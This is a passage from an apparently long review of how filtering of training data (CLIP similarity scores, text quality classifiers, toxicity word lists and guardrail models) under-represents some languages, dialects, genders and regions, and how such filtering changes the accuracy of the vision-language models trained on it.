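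OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions, so some gap of this kind is unsurprising. LAION scored captions in other languages with a multilingual CLIP and a lower threshold, so it doesn't follow directly that its multilingual data must lean towards Western languages too, as Hong and colleagues infer. Testing that would require running LAION's own filter on raw data.

Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) directly tested how much language matters in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*. They filtered a CommonPool of 128 million pairs, translated every caption into English and filtered the pool again, keeping the top 30% both times. Their main filter was a public data filtering network, not OpenAI's CLIP. The pass rates in the table depend on their estimate that a third of the pool is English.

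| Captions | English pairs kept | Other pairs kept | English pass rate | Other pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4 million | 18.0 million | 48% | 21% |
| Translated into English | 15.4 million | 23.0 million | 36% | 27% |

With the original captions, this newer filter gives almost the same pass rates as the one in the audit. Translating the captions narrows the gap from 27 points to 9. The pictures and websites stayed the same, so the language of the captions must have caused about two thirds of the gap.

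The remaining 9 points are harder to interpret because translation adds errors, especially when a caption is a string of keywords or mixes languages. Nguyen and colleagues translated a sample of captions into English and back, then measured how similar the result was to the original. Similarity averaged 0.63, where 1 is a perfect match, and was close to zero for Karachay-Balkar, a language of the North Caucasus. Better translation might shrink the gap further.

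Filtering by language also changes what the pictures show. Using only the image, a simple classifier correctly predicted whether the caption was in English 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nguyen and colleagues cite the kiji, Japan's national bird, which people are more likely to mention in Japanese than in English. Ordinary objects such as stoves also look different in images with non-English captions.

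### Western and non-Western websites

Websites with Western country domains had most of the highest pass rates, and those with non-Western domains had most of the lowest. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked up the web servers' locations. Most servers appeared to be in the United States, though the team note that this may partly depend on where they ran the lookup.

Among English captions alone, the gaps were much smaller, and some non-Western countries had high pass rates. Much of the apparent preference for Western countries is therefore a preference for English. Many non-Western countries still had low pass rates, which could reflect differences in subject matter, in the English of the captions, or in how CLIP handles the pictures.

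### Stock photos and news

The filter favours websites that sell images. Stock-photo agencies and online shops make up most of the 20 large websites with the highest pass rates. Stock photos had the highest pass rate of the website categories the team compared, 20 percentage points above the next. Teachers Pay Teachers, a marketplace where teachers sell worksheets, also ranked near the top. Sites where users post content, such as Pinterest and WordPress, contribute many images but don't have especially high pass rates.

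Stock agencies have good reason to describe each picture precisely, because their customers find pictures by text search. Precise descriptions also raise the CLIP score. These images are often under copyright, and some came from thumbnails without watermarks.

Popular news sites scored above average, and British and American ones scored well above those from other countries. *The New York Times* had a much higher pass rate than the pool as a whole. But a broader category of news and media sites passed less often than average, so the filter seems to favour certain large publishers rather than news in general.

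Hong and colleagues suggest that these results could matter in copyright cases, because American courts consider how a use affects the market for the original work. A filter that keeps a publisher's images at an above-average rate gives them more weight in training than a random sample would. But a high pass rate doesn't show that the publisher makes up a large share of the data. No one outside OpenAI knows whether the company filtered its training data this way, which limits what the audit can add to the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI.

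### Biased filter or different captions?

A gap in pass rates doesn't prove that CLIP treats two groups differently. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that images of one group may come from websites with better alt-text, in which case even an unbiased filter would keep more of them. They cite a survey of a million popular home pages in which 22.1% of images had no alt-text, and 10.9% of those with alt-text had something useless such as "blank".

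A seven-point difference in the share of images with good captions would be enough to produce the gender gap. Suppose a filter passes 60% of well-captioned images and 10% of badly captioned ones, regardless of who is in them. If 37% of images of men and 30% of images of women have good captions, the filter passes 28.5% of the images of men and 25% of the images of women, close to the rates in the audit.

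Girrbach and colleagues counted the captions in LAION-400M whose wording was clearly positive or negative. A third of those beside pictures of men were negative, compared with about a fifth of those beside pictures of women. This makes it hard to assume that people caption all groups alike, though the study measured tone, not accuracy, and the captions had already passed LAION's filter.

Hong and colleagues argue that the gaps matter whatever their cause, since the resulting dataset contains less data about some groups either way. That is true, but anyone who wants to fix the gaps needs to know whether the cause is a biased scorer or bad captions in order to decide which to replace.

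An experiment could separate the two causes. Researchers could draw a random sample of images from each group, have people write new captions to a common standard without seeing the original alt-text, and score the pairs again. Any gap that remained would come from how CLIP handles the images, provided the new captions were equally good for both groups. If the gap disappeared, the original alt-text would be the likely cause. The team say that checking alt-text across all of CommonPool is infeasible, but a sample of about 2,100 images per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 3.8 points.

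For LGBTQ+ keywords, the researchers would have to vary the caption instead. They could give the same picture two true captions, such as "a lesbian couple at their wedding" and "a married couple at their wedding", and compare the scores. They would also need control words that are equally rare and hard to detect in a picture, since a word like "Lutheran" might lower the score just as much.

### What is known about CLIP itself

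Studies published before the audit gave reasons to suspect CLIP. Hong and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Agarwal and others, in which CLIP misclassified pictures of Black people as non-human more often than pictures of other groups, and labelled men "executive" or "doctor" more often than women. Wolfe and Caliskan found in 2022 that CLIP associated pictures of white people more strongly with being American. In 2021, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe constructed examples in which a racist or misogynist caption would pass LAION's filter but a harmless description of the same picture would not.

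If such associations lead CLIP to score "doctor" lower beside a woman than beside a man, a filter will drop more accurate captions of female doctors. Hong and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing how often common words passed the filter alongside words for men and alongside words for women. They reported only the 20 words with the largest gap in each direction. "Technology" and "career" passed more often with men, and "queen" and "valentines" with women, but the men's list also included "Texas" and "comfortable". A search through many words will turn up some large gaps by chance.

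Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on this point in *Bias at the End of the Score*. They tested CLIP and several other image-scoring models on sets of matched pictures that differ mainly in the person's apparent race or gender. They scored every picture in a set against the same text, so alt-text cannot explain differences within a set. On average across the models, about 27 of the 30 texts with the largest gender differences named occupations. The models tended to score men higher for jobs that mostly men do, and women higher for jobs that mostly women do. They also scored men higher for a good number of jobs in which women are the majority, but not the other way round.

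Their results on race contradict the order in the audit. CLIP generally ranked pictures of Black people last, whereas images grouped as Black had the highest pass rate in CommonPool. Both can be true, because CLIP might score a Black person slightly lower for a given caption while pictures of Black people on the web have captions that fit better. The filter's bias and the differences in alt-text would then have opposite effects on the pass rate, and the audit would show only the net effect.

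This reading needs some caution because the matched pictures also differ in details such as earrings, facial hair and background, and the texts were short descriptions rather than real alt-text. Abdel Magid and colleagues also ranked the groups without applying a filter's threshold, and a consistent ranking can come from very small differences in score. They report that the racial differences were smaller for CLIP than for two models trained on human preferences.

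*Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (2025) found no significant difference in how closely CLIP matched Latino and white faces to the word "person", using samples balanced by age and gender. The reported sample size was 50. With 50 faces in each group, the test would have missed differences smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations, which is roughly six times the shift behind the gender gap in CommonPool. The result therefore can't rule out a bias large enough to matter for filtering.

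### A filter that ignores captions

LAION's aesthetics predictor, a model that rates how attractive a picture is, offers another way to examine the alt-text explanation. It doesn't use the caption, so a badly written one can't lower the score. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited the predictor with similar identity keywords, comparing the roughly 625,000 images that scored at least 6.5 with the 1.2 billion that scored at least 4.5.

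Images whose captions mention LGBTQ+ people were again less likely to pass. Only 102 captions in the top set contained "gay" and 20 contained "lesbian", against 15,706 with "woman" or "women". Images with captions about men were less likely to pass than those with captions about women, whereas Hong and colleagues found the opposite gap for faces. Captions that mention Muslims or Jews were underrepresented, while those that mention Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were overrepresented.

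The LGBTQ+ result shows that a learned filter can exclude this content even when caption quality plays no part in the score, but not that CLIP excludes it for the same reason. A picture with "gay" in its caption may be a news photograph or a book cover, while the predictor favours painterly landscapes and portraits. The images had already passed LAION's CLIP filter. When a developer applies one filter after another, a group's pass rates relative to other groups multiply, so a group with low relative rates on both filters can almost disappear.

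### Setting thresholds by group

Nicolicioiu and colleagues suggest filtering different subgroups at different levels to preserve diversity. In the gender example, a developer could keep the top 27% of male-labelled and female-labelled images separately. That would keep about as many images in total and leave the male surplus at 42%, the same as before filtering.

Separate thresholds are easiest to set by language, because software can detect it fairly reliably. Setting them by gender or race would require labels for billions of people, with the errors described above, and many developers would be reluctant to create such labels. If the gaps come mainly from poor alt-text, lower thresholds would also let in more captions that don't describe their pictures. Writing new captions would then be better, at least if the captioning model describes every group equally well.

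## How text filters judge quality and toxicity, and whom they exclude

Developers who filter plain text have to supply their own standard, because there is no image to check the text against. To judge quality, they collect examples of writing they consider good. To judge toxicity, they collect examples of abuse or list forbidden words.

### A quality classifier, step by step

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method of filtering text for quality and tests why it works. A developer first chooses a reference set, a small body of text that represents good quality. For GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit. Nait Saada and colleagues tried several sets, including OpenOrca (about 3 million questions with answers from language models) and ARC-Easy (a test of school science questions).

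Next, a small language model turns every document into a vector, here of 384 numbers. The developer takes equal numbers of documents from the reference set and the raw web and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier multiplies each of the 384 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the document is to have come from the reference set. The only information about quality in the training data is which of the two sources each document came from.

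The classifier then scores every page in the raw corpus, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring pages, say the top 10%. Some developers use a softer rule. For GPT-3, OpenAI sampled pages at random but favored those with higher scores, so some low-scoring pages got through.

An ideal classifier would give a document x the score

score(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref(x) is the document's probability in the reference set and p_web(x) its probability on the raw web. As with CLIP, the ranking depends on a ratio, here p_ref / p_web. The table shows the effect with invented numbers.

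| Kind of page | Per 1,000 in the reference set | Per 1,000 on the raw web | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations of how something works | 20 | 10 | 0.67 |
| Shop pages | 40 | 80 | 0.33 |
| Conversations in a regional dialect | 1 | 10 | 0.09 |
| Lists of search keywords | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |

Shop pages are twice as common as explanations in this reference set, but they rank lower because they outnumber explanations by even more on the raw web. The conversations in dialect may have nothing wrong with them, but they score low because the reference set contains hardly any.

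### Removing bad text, not finding the best

Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether a quality classifier finds web pages like those in its reference set, as many developers assume. They trained models of 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections. With most reference sets, accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose as the filter got stricter. But a strict enough filter made the models worse at predicting the reference text, except when ARC-Easy was itself the reference set. With some sets, they eventually predicted it less well than a model trained on unfiltered data.

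To find out why, the team sorted one reference set into ten groups by the classifier's own scores. As the filter got stricter, the models steadily improved at predicting the top-scoring group and became much worse at predicting the bottom one, which contains the reference documents that look most like ordinary web pages. The classifier therefore filters the reference set too, and in effect selects against text typical of the raw web. This helps because much of the raw web is junk. The team conclude that quality filtering is useful mainly because it removes bad data at scale, not because it picks out a small, high-quality subset.

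In another experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of a web corpus, then used that selection as a new reference set and kept the top 1% by the new scores. A model trained on the first selection reached 50.1% accuracy, and one trained on the second reached 53.8%. They take this as evidence that filtered data can beat the reference set itself, even when there is plenty of reference text. But both selections consisted of web pages, so the experiment doesn't compare filtered web text with human-curated writing.

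They also asked whether the score measures quality in a stronger sense. They argue that a model trained on clean data should outperform one trained on dirty data, even when both are tested on the dirty data, because clean data is easier to learn from. This mostly held when they dirtied text by shuffling its words, but not when they sorted text by quality score. Some pages with middling scores were more useful than the top 5%.

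A classifier trained on OpenOrca gave short documents higher quality scores because OpenOrca's texts are shorter than typical web documents. Changing the lengths of the reference texts removed this bias only when combined with choosing shorter web pages for the classifier's other class. A classifier trained on KnowledgePile instead showed no such bias.

### The developers' case

The strongest argument for quality filtering is that it makes models better at the tasks developers test. The classifiers also take little enough compute to run on trillions of words. Developers used them to filter training data for GPT-3, Meta's LLaMA and Google's PaLM, and to build the open corpus DCLM. Leaving the web unfiltered would not be neutral, since spam and repeated legal notices would take up much of a limited training budget.

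*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering out toxic text made a model produce less of it, but also made the model worse at recognising it. Quality filtering made the model's output more toxic, so it could not replace toxicity filtering.

As with CLIP filters and ImageNet, good benchmark results can hide losses elsewhere. Nait Saada and colleagues found no reference set that was best for every benchmark, and suggest treating the classifier as a way to match training data to particular tests.

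### Three earlier audits

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a corpus whose makers dropped every document containing a word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled for a search engine's suggestions. This filter removed 42% of the documents that a dialect classifier labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned, but 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned. Only 31% of the removed documents fell into largely sexual groups, while others concerned medicine, law or politics. The filter was especially likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation, a pattern the CLIP audit later found as well.

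*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt GPT-3's quality classifier and scored 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas got higher scores, but each effect was modest. A doubling of local home values was associated with a rise of one percentage point. Topic mattered far more, with opinion pieces about Trump and the election scoring 35 points above those about food. The scores did not distinguish reliable news outlets from unreliable ones. Longer articles scored higher, whereas the OpenOrca classifier favors shorter text.

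*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to learn who made each site, then tested ten quality and language filters on other pages from those sites. The quality classifiers largely filtered by topic. Dropping the 10% of pages that a classifier like GPT-3's scored lowest removed 33% of pages by home inspectors. Contrary to the team's expectation, pages by individuals passed more often than pages by organisations. Several language filters gave low scores to English pages from Asia, partly because those pages also contained text in other languages.

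### African American Language

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used the same dialect classifier to search 12 open pretraining corpora for African American Language, their term for what Dodge and colleagues call African American English. Many African Americans use this variety, which has its own grammar. In "He be driving", for instance, "be" marks a habit. They found it in 0.18% of the documents in RedPajama-v2, which its makers filtered only lightly, and in 0.07% of those in C4. The share was 0.03% in FineWeb but 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only pages that a classifier rates as educational.

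The team then ran 16 learned filters, including quality, toxicity and language classifiers, on two sets of documents from RedPajama-v2, one labelled African American Language and the other White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the 16 gave the African American Language set a lower average score. Two of the three exceptions were trained on Wikipedia, so using formal text as the reference set doesn't always put the dialect at a disadvantage.

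These results depend on the dialect labels, which are not very reliable. Three linguistically trained speakers of African American Language checked a sample of C4 documents for features of the dialect. They found them in 45% of the documents to which the classifier gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those above 90%. Many of the mislabelled documents were lists of search terms and names of rappers.

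The filter comparison used only documents with a probability of at least 80%. If RedPajama-v2 resembles C4 in this respect, most of the documents in its African American Language set were not in the dialect, and some were keyword spam that a quality filter should remove. Documents in that set were also about a third shorter on average than those in the other set, which would affect any filter sensitive to length. The direction of the finding is plausible, but the experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from dialect.

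The 42% figure for C4 has the same weakness, but this figure has some support from the speakers' judgments. The speakers found the dialect more often in the documents the word list had removed than in those it had left in.

Deas and colleagues also tested the 16 filters on interview transcripts, tweets and hip hop lyrics. Eleven of the filters gave the transcripts the highest scores, and 12 scored the tweets above the lyrics, so scores also vary by genre within the dialect. Few transcripts of everyday speech exist online, however, and the team suggest that the choice of sources may affect the dialect's representation more than the filters do.

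The text that remains in the corpora often represents the dialect poorly. The speakers judged 51% of the C4 texts in which they found its features unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be written by a human, and others came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. A looser filter would therefore let in more imitation along with more genuine use of the dialect.

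There is similar evidence for toxicity classifiers. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) ran a public classifier on 10,000 tweets labelled African American English and 10,000 labelled Standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the first group and 0.15 for the second. Both this classifier and the toxicity filter for the open corpus Dolma were trained on the Jigsaw collection of online comments. But the dialect labels again came from a model, and the tweets differed in content as well as dialect, so some of the gap may reflect real differences in swearing or insults. A better test would score pairs such as "She is at the library studying" and "She at the library studying", which differ only in grammar.

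### How much each kind of filter removes

A large gap in removal rates matters less if the filter removes very little. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that many recent ones give few details about filtering. It then ran seven filters on English pages from Common Crawl and measured the share of sentences about named people that each removed. The "post-colonial" groups include people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

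| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3% |
| Hatebase slur list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check toxicity classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
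| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as reference | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, popular web pages as reference | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier's conclusion that filtering affects women most holds for C4's word list and two of the toxicity classifiers, but both quality classifiers removed a larger share of sentences about men and removed far more text overall. Women made up about 21.5% of the mentions in the unfiltered sample. If mentions disappear at the same rate as sentences, the C4 word list lowers that share to about 21.2%, while the stricter quality classifier raises it to about 24.7%. To find who is missing from a corpus, it therefore makes sense to check the quality classifier first. Toxicity filters can still greatly affect small groups whose names appear on a word list.

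### The 2026 audit

In June 2026 a team including both of those researchers published a larger audit of toxicity filters, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026). The team tested four pretraining filters and three guardrails on Common Crawl sentences that mention people's gender or region of origin. Guardrails are models that screen the inputs and outputs of a finished language model. The table gives the share of sentences each system flagged.

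| System | Type | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's list | Word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% | 99.3% |
| Hatebase | Word list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| Dolma's classifier | Learned filter | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | Learned filter | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Guardrail | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% | 95.9% |
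| MD-Judge | Guardrail | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | Guardrail | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% | 98.7% |

Of the four pretraining filters that Stranisci and colleagues tested, only C4's word list, which consists largely of sexual vocabulary, flagged transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones. The two learned filters, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, did not, and the Hatebase list flagged cisgender mentions slightly more often. Stranisci and colleagues write that all the filters and guardrails flag marginalised groups too often, but their figures for the learned filters don't support this.

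The learned filters did not always treat groups equally. Dolma's classifier flagged 50.9% of sentences in the category for people questioning their gender, about twice its rate for men. But the researchers found gender terms by matching strings of text, so some of these sentences may just contain the ordinary verb "questioning".

The guardrails are learned models too, and all three flagged mentions of transgender people and women more often, so learning from examples does not by itself prevent the pattern. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed with C4's word list at a level about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, possibly because both they and the word list react to sexual content, which Dolma's classifier and HateBERT were not mainly built to detect.

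The flag rates are much higher than the few percent in the 2025 study because the team, by its own description, included only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The four filters' rates for any group must therefore add up to at least 100%. For Central America, the other three filters together flag at most 8.7% of mentions, so C4's list would have to flag at least 91.3%, even if it rarely flagged such mentions on the web as a whole. For transgender mentions, the same arithmetic gives at least 75.9%, just below the reported 76.8%.

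The cisgender figures don't fit this description because they add up to only 77.3%, so some of those sentences must not have been flagged by any filter. Without knowing what each percentage is a share of, readers can't use the table to tell how many mentions of a group a pretraining corpus would lose, and even comparisons between groups are uncertain.

The paper gives no separate sentence count for Central America, only a total of 9,975 for all 17 world regions and a minimum of 50 for each region in the analysis. The Central American sample must contain at least 400 sentences, because a rate of 0.2% is impossible with fewer. But hundreds of sentences could come from a few websites, and the reported margins of error are calculated as if the sentences were independent. If many came from pornographic sites that label performers by nationality, the 99.3% would reflect those sites rather than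 how the list treats Central Americans in general. A breakdown by website would show whether they did.

The team also ran the guardrails on 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged. Each guardrail classified between 3,921 and 10,800 of them as unsafe, or roughly 1.5% to 4%. About two thirds of Llama Guard's flags were for privacy or intellectual property, which toxicity filters don't cover. Developers need separate filters to remove private data or dangerous knowledge.

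### What two annotators would keep

Two linguistics students each read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove the document. Stranisci and colleagues report that the students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. For example, Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence about scraping skin off a wart to examine it, but one student wanted to keep it as health information.

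This does not mean that 88.5% of what filters remove from the web is harmless. The team deliberately oversampled sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, which are likely to be harder cases than usual. A random sample of flagged sentences would probably contain more that people agree to remove. The annotators were also asked about removing a whole document, although they were judging single sentences.

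The two students gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences, but their agreement beyond chance was only moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.46). Both usually chose to keep a sentence, so they would often have agreed by chance. If both chose to remove the same number, these figures imply that each removed about 17% of the sentences, and that they agreed on removing about 9% and disagreed about another 15%.

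The annotators recommended removing 41 sentences for presenting sex workers as commodities, but keeping 22 others, including an advert for call girls in Hyderabad, because removing them would make sex workers less visible. A larger and more varied group of annotators might decide differently, which would change the 88.5% figure.

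## What filtered data does to the models trained on it

A filter can discard most of the pictures from a country and still leave enough for a model to learn from. To find out whether the missing pictures matter, researchers have to train models on data selected in different ways and compare them, which takes far more computation than counting captions. Most such comparisons also change something besides the filter, such as the dataset's language or size.

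### Three selections of the same size

The cleanest comparison comes from *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025). The Google DeepMind team collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web and removed only harmful images and personal information. They then made three training sets of 5 billion pairs each. For the first, they selected English pairs with OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the CLIP model from the CommonPool audit. For the second, they used their own classifier, trained on web data to separate matching pairs from mismatched ones. The third was a random sample of English pairs. They trained a ViT-L on each set.

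Because the two sets are the same size, a difference between the model trained on CLIP-filtered pairs and the model trained on random pairs should come from which pairs the filter chose. The filter was strict. It kept roughly one English pair in seven, assuming English makes up the same share of pairs as it does of web pages in the collection, about 35%.

The team tested the models on 15 standard tasks and six that they class as measuring cultural diversity. The standard ones, which they call Western-centric, include ImageNet and matching photographs to captions, but also recognising bird species and tissue samples. The cultural tasks draw on three collections of pictures:

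- Dollar Street has about 38,000 photographs of household items from 63 countries, labelled with the household's monthly income.
- GeoDE has about 62,000 photographs of 40 kinds of object, taken in six regions of the world.
- The landmarks set, a selection from a larger Google dataset, shows 884 landmarks in 84 countries.

In the naming tasks, a model has to choose the right name for an object or landmark from a list. The geolocation tasks come from *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024). Researchers fit a simple classifier to the model's image vectors for a few pictures from each country or region, here ten. The classifier then guesses where other pictures were taken, which it can do well only if the vectors carry information about place.

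The table gives accuracy after each model had processed 30 billion examples, or six passes through its data.

| Test | Random English pairs | Chosen by CLIP | Chosen by the team's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.7% | 76.1% | 73.6% |
| COCO, finding the caption for a picture | 63.0% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| **Average of 15 standard tasks** | 76.8% | 77.9% | 76.6% |
| Dollar Street, naming objects | 50.6% | 48.6% | 52.9% |
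| GeoDE, naming objects | 93.8% | 92.8% | 92.5% |
| Naming landmarks | 55.8% | 53.6% | 29.8% |
| Dollar Street, guessing the country | 27.5% | 17.2% | 12.2% |
| GeoDE, guessing the country | 31.2% | 21.8% | 13.2% |
| GeoDE, guessing the region | 44.2% | 36.3% | 28.7% |
| **Average of 6 cultural tasks** | 50.5% | 45.0% | 38.2% |

The CLIP-filtered model scored 1.1 points higher on the standard tasks and 5.5 points lower on the cultural ones. Geolocation accounts for about five sixths of that drop. On the three naming tasks alone, the model scored only 1.8 points lower on average. A model that can't tell a Kenyan kitchen from a Peruvian one may still recognise the stove, so the 5.5-point average drop overstates how often the filter would make a model fail at an ordinary task.

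The tradeoff also got worse with longer training. After 1 billion examples, the CLIP-filtered model led by 3.4 points on the standard tasks and trailed by 0.8 on the cultural ones. The lead then shrank and the deficit grew, though not smoothly. This agrees with the smaller experiments in which strict filters suited short training runs better than long ones. On landmarks, the CLIP-filtered model was ahead at every checkpoint except the last. Wang and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so differences of a point or two could be chance, but the geolocation gaps are much too large to be chance.

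### Is the loss really cultural?

The detailed results don't show the filter harming poor or non-Western households most. On Dollar Street, the CLIP-filtered model lost 0.8 points among the poorest households and 3.4 among the richest, relative to the random selection. On GeoDE, it did worse in all six regions, losing 0.8 points in Europe and 0.6 in Africa.

The kind of photograph the filter keeps may explain this. The audit of CommonPool found that CLIP passes stock photos and product pictures at high rates. These often show an object against a plain background, whereas Dollar Street shows objects in people's homes. A model trained mostly on tidy pictures would train on fewer cluttered rooms from anywhere in the world, and would learn little about the surroundings that indicate which country a photo comes from. Nobody has tested this directly, but researchers could do so by filtering equal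 numbers of stock photos and home snapshots separately, then training on the mixture.

The team's own classifier beat random selection at naming Dollar Street objects but nearly halved accuracy on landmarks. The paper doesn't make clear whether this classifier's selection was limited to English. If it contained many other languages, the model would be at a disadvantage on the landmark test, which uses English names. Language could not explain the poor geolocation results, however, because the geolocation classifier uses only the pictures.

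The team also tested for gender bias by matching random ImageNet pictures, most of which don't show a person, with the words "Male" and "Female" and recording which word each model scored higher. The model trained on random English pairs was 31 points away from an even split, and the CLIP-filtered one was 14 points away. The CLIP-filtered model was the most balanced of the three at every checkpoint, even though CLIP filtering had increased the surplus of male faces in CommonPool. This test may depend more on how captions use the two words than on how many men and women a dataset shows, so counting faces is a poor way to predict the result.

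### What a larger raw dataset adds

Filters also make datasets smaller, an effect the 5-billion-pair comparison excludes by design. Wang and colleagues measured that effect separately by training models on random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs from their unfiltered collection, and on the full 100 billion. Every model processed 100 billion examples, so training passed through the smallest sample 100 times and the full collection once.

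Training on 100 billion pairs instead of 10 billion raised a ViT-L's accuracy at guessing the country of a Dollar Street picture from 35.9% to 41.7%. The smaller model gained 3.7 points and the larger one gained 5.4. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. The largest model's ImageNet accuracy rose from 74.4% to 75.1%, and the team found no statistically significant improvement over the standard tasks as a whole.

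Rare content explains the difference. Even the smallest sample has plenty of examples of common things such as dogs and cars, but Telugu makes up only about 0.036% of the collection, or some 360,000 pairs in the smallest sample and 36 million in the full one. A ViT-L trained on the smallest sample found the right Telugu caption for a picture 3.9% of the time, compared with 23.3% for the middle sample and 30.3% for the full collection.

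A filter that discards nine tenths of its pool leaves fewer examples of every subject, and it may also discard rare subjects at a higher rate. The experiments don't show how these two effects combine for rare subjects, because the study didn't train models on both a filtered set and the whole pool it came from under the same conditions.

More data did not reduce gender associations. The ViT-L preferred "Male" for random pictures 86.4% of the time with 10 billion pairs and 85.5% with 100 billion, and links between gender and occupations such as nurse and doctor did not weaken. Wang and colleagues write that the larger dataset narrowed gaps in accuracy between groups, but their figures support this for regions and barely for income. On Dollar Street, the accuracy gap between rich and poor households shrank by about a point in two of the models and grew by 0.6 points in the third.

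The benefits may also disappear in larger systems. The team built the image encoders into PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about pictures, and tested it on about 40 tasks. On average, the encoder trained on 1 billion pairs did about as well as the one trained on 100 billion. Few of those tasks concern particular cultures, so the tests might not reveal the difference.

### Keeping only English

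Many developers drop all non-English captions before or while they filter by score. To test that choice, Pouget and colleagues trained SigLIP models on the English part of a Google web dataset, on the whole dataset, and on the whole dataset with every caption machine-translated into English. SigLIP works like CLIP but learns from each image-text pair separately. Each model processed 10 billion examples, and the figures below are averages over three runs.

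| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| COCO, finding the caption for a picture | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |
| Dollar Street, naming objects | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| GeoDE, naming objects | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| Naming landmarks | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Dollar Street, guessing the country | 17.5% | 21.5% | 20.4% |
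| GeoDE, guessing the country | 16.4% | 26.3% | 26.2% |

Training on English-only data gave better results on the usual benchmarks and worse results on all the others. When the English-only model misidentified a landmark, it often placed it in an English-speaking country. For example, it mistook the Milad Tower in Iran for Toronto's CN Tower, and São Paulo's cathedral for a basilica in Montreal.

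Here the losses did fall more heavily on poor households. The gap in Dollar Street accuracy between the richest and poorest groups was 32.5 points with English-only data and 27.4 points with translated global data. In the DeepMind comparison, where the random and CLIP-filtered sets were both English, the CLIP filter slightly narrowed this gap. These results suggest that the language rule harms accuracy for poor households more than the CLIP score does, though the two teams used models of different sizes.

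Pouget and colleagues' main experiment can't show the effect of the score itself, because they didn't use one to build any of the datasets. In a smaller follow-up, they removed about 60% of the data with an image-text similarity model trained on global data and again compared English with translated global pairs. Models trained on the global data still did better at recognizing landmarks (30.7% against 28.2%) and at guessing the country of GeoDE pictures (14.7% against 10.1%). Since the team filtered both sets, this shows that the effect of language persists after quality filtering, but it doesn't show what effect the filtering had. The English set is also a subset of the global one, so some of its disadvantage may come from having fewer distinct pairs.

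Removing bad captions may reduce or eliminate the ImageNet accuracy lost by training on global data. In the follow-up, translated global data trailed by only 0.6 points on ImageNet, compared with 2.1 in the main experiment. Nguyen and colleagues filtered their pool again after translating its captions and, according to *WAON*, found that translated data improved results on both English-centred and geographically diverse tests.

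A multilingual test cannot replace a cultural one. Crossmodal-3600 has 100 pictures from each of 36 language regions, yet Pouget and colleagues found no significant difference between their models with either its English or its translated captions. Many of the non-Western pictures look like tourists' photographs, and 12 of the 100 from the Arab world show cars.

### LAION-400M against LAION-2B

LAION published no unfiltered version of its data, so researchers who study its effects can only compare one filtered dataset with another. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024), Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues compared openly available CLIP models trained on LAION-400M with those trained on the English part of LAION-5B. For each of the 597 portraits in the Chicago Face Database, each model chose one of eight labels: "human being", "animal", three species of ape, "thief", "criminal" and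 "suspicious person". All but the first came from OpenAI's test of CLIP. The table shows how often models of two sizes labelled men "criminal".

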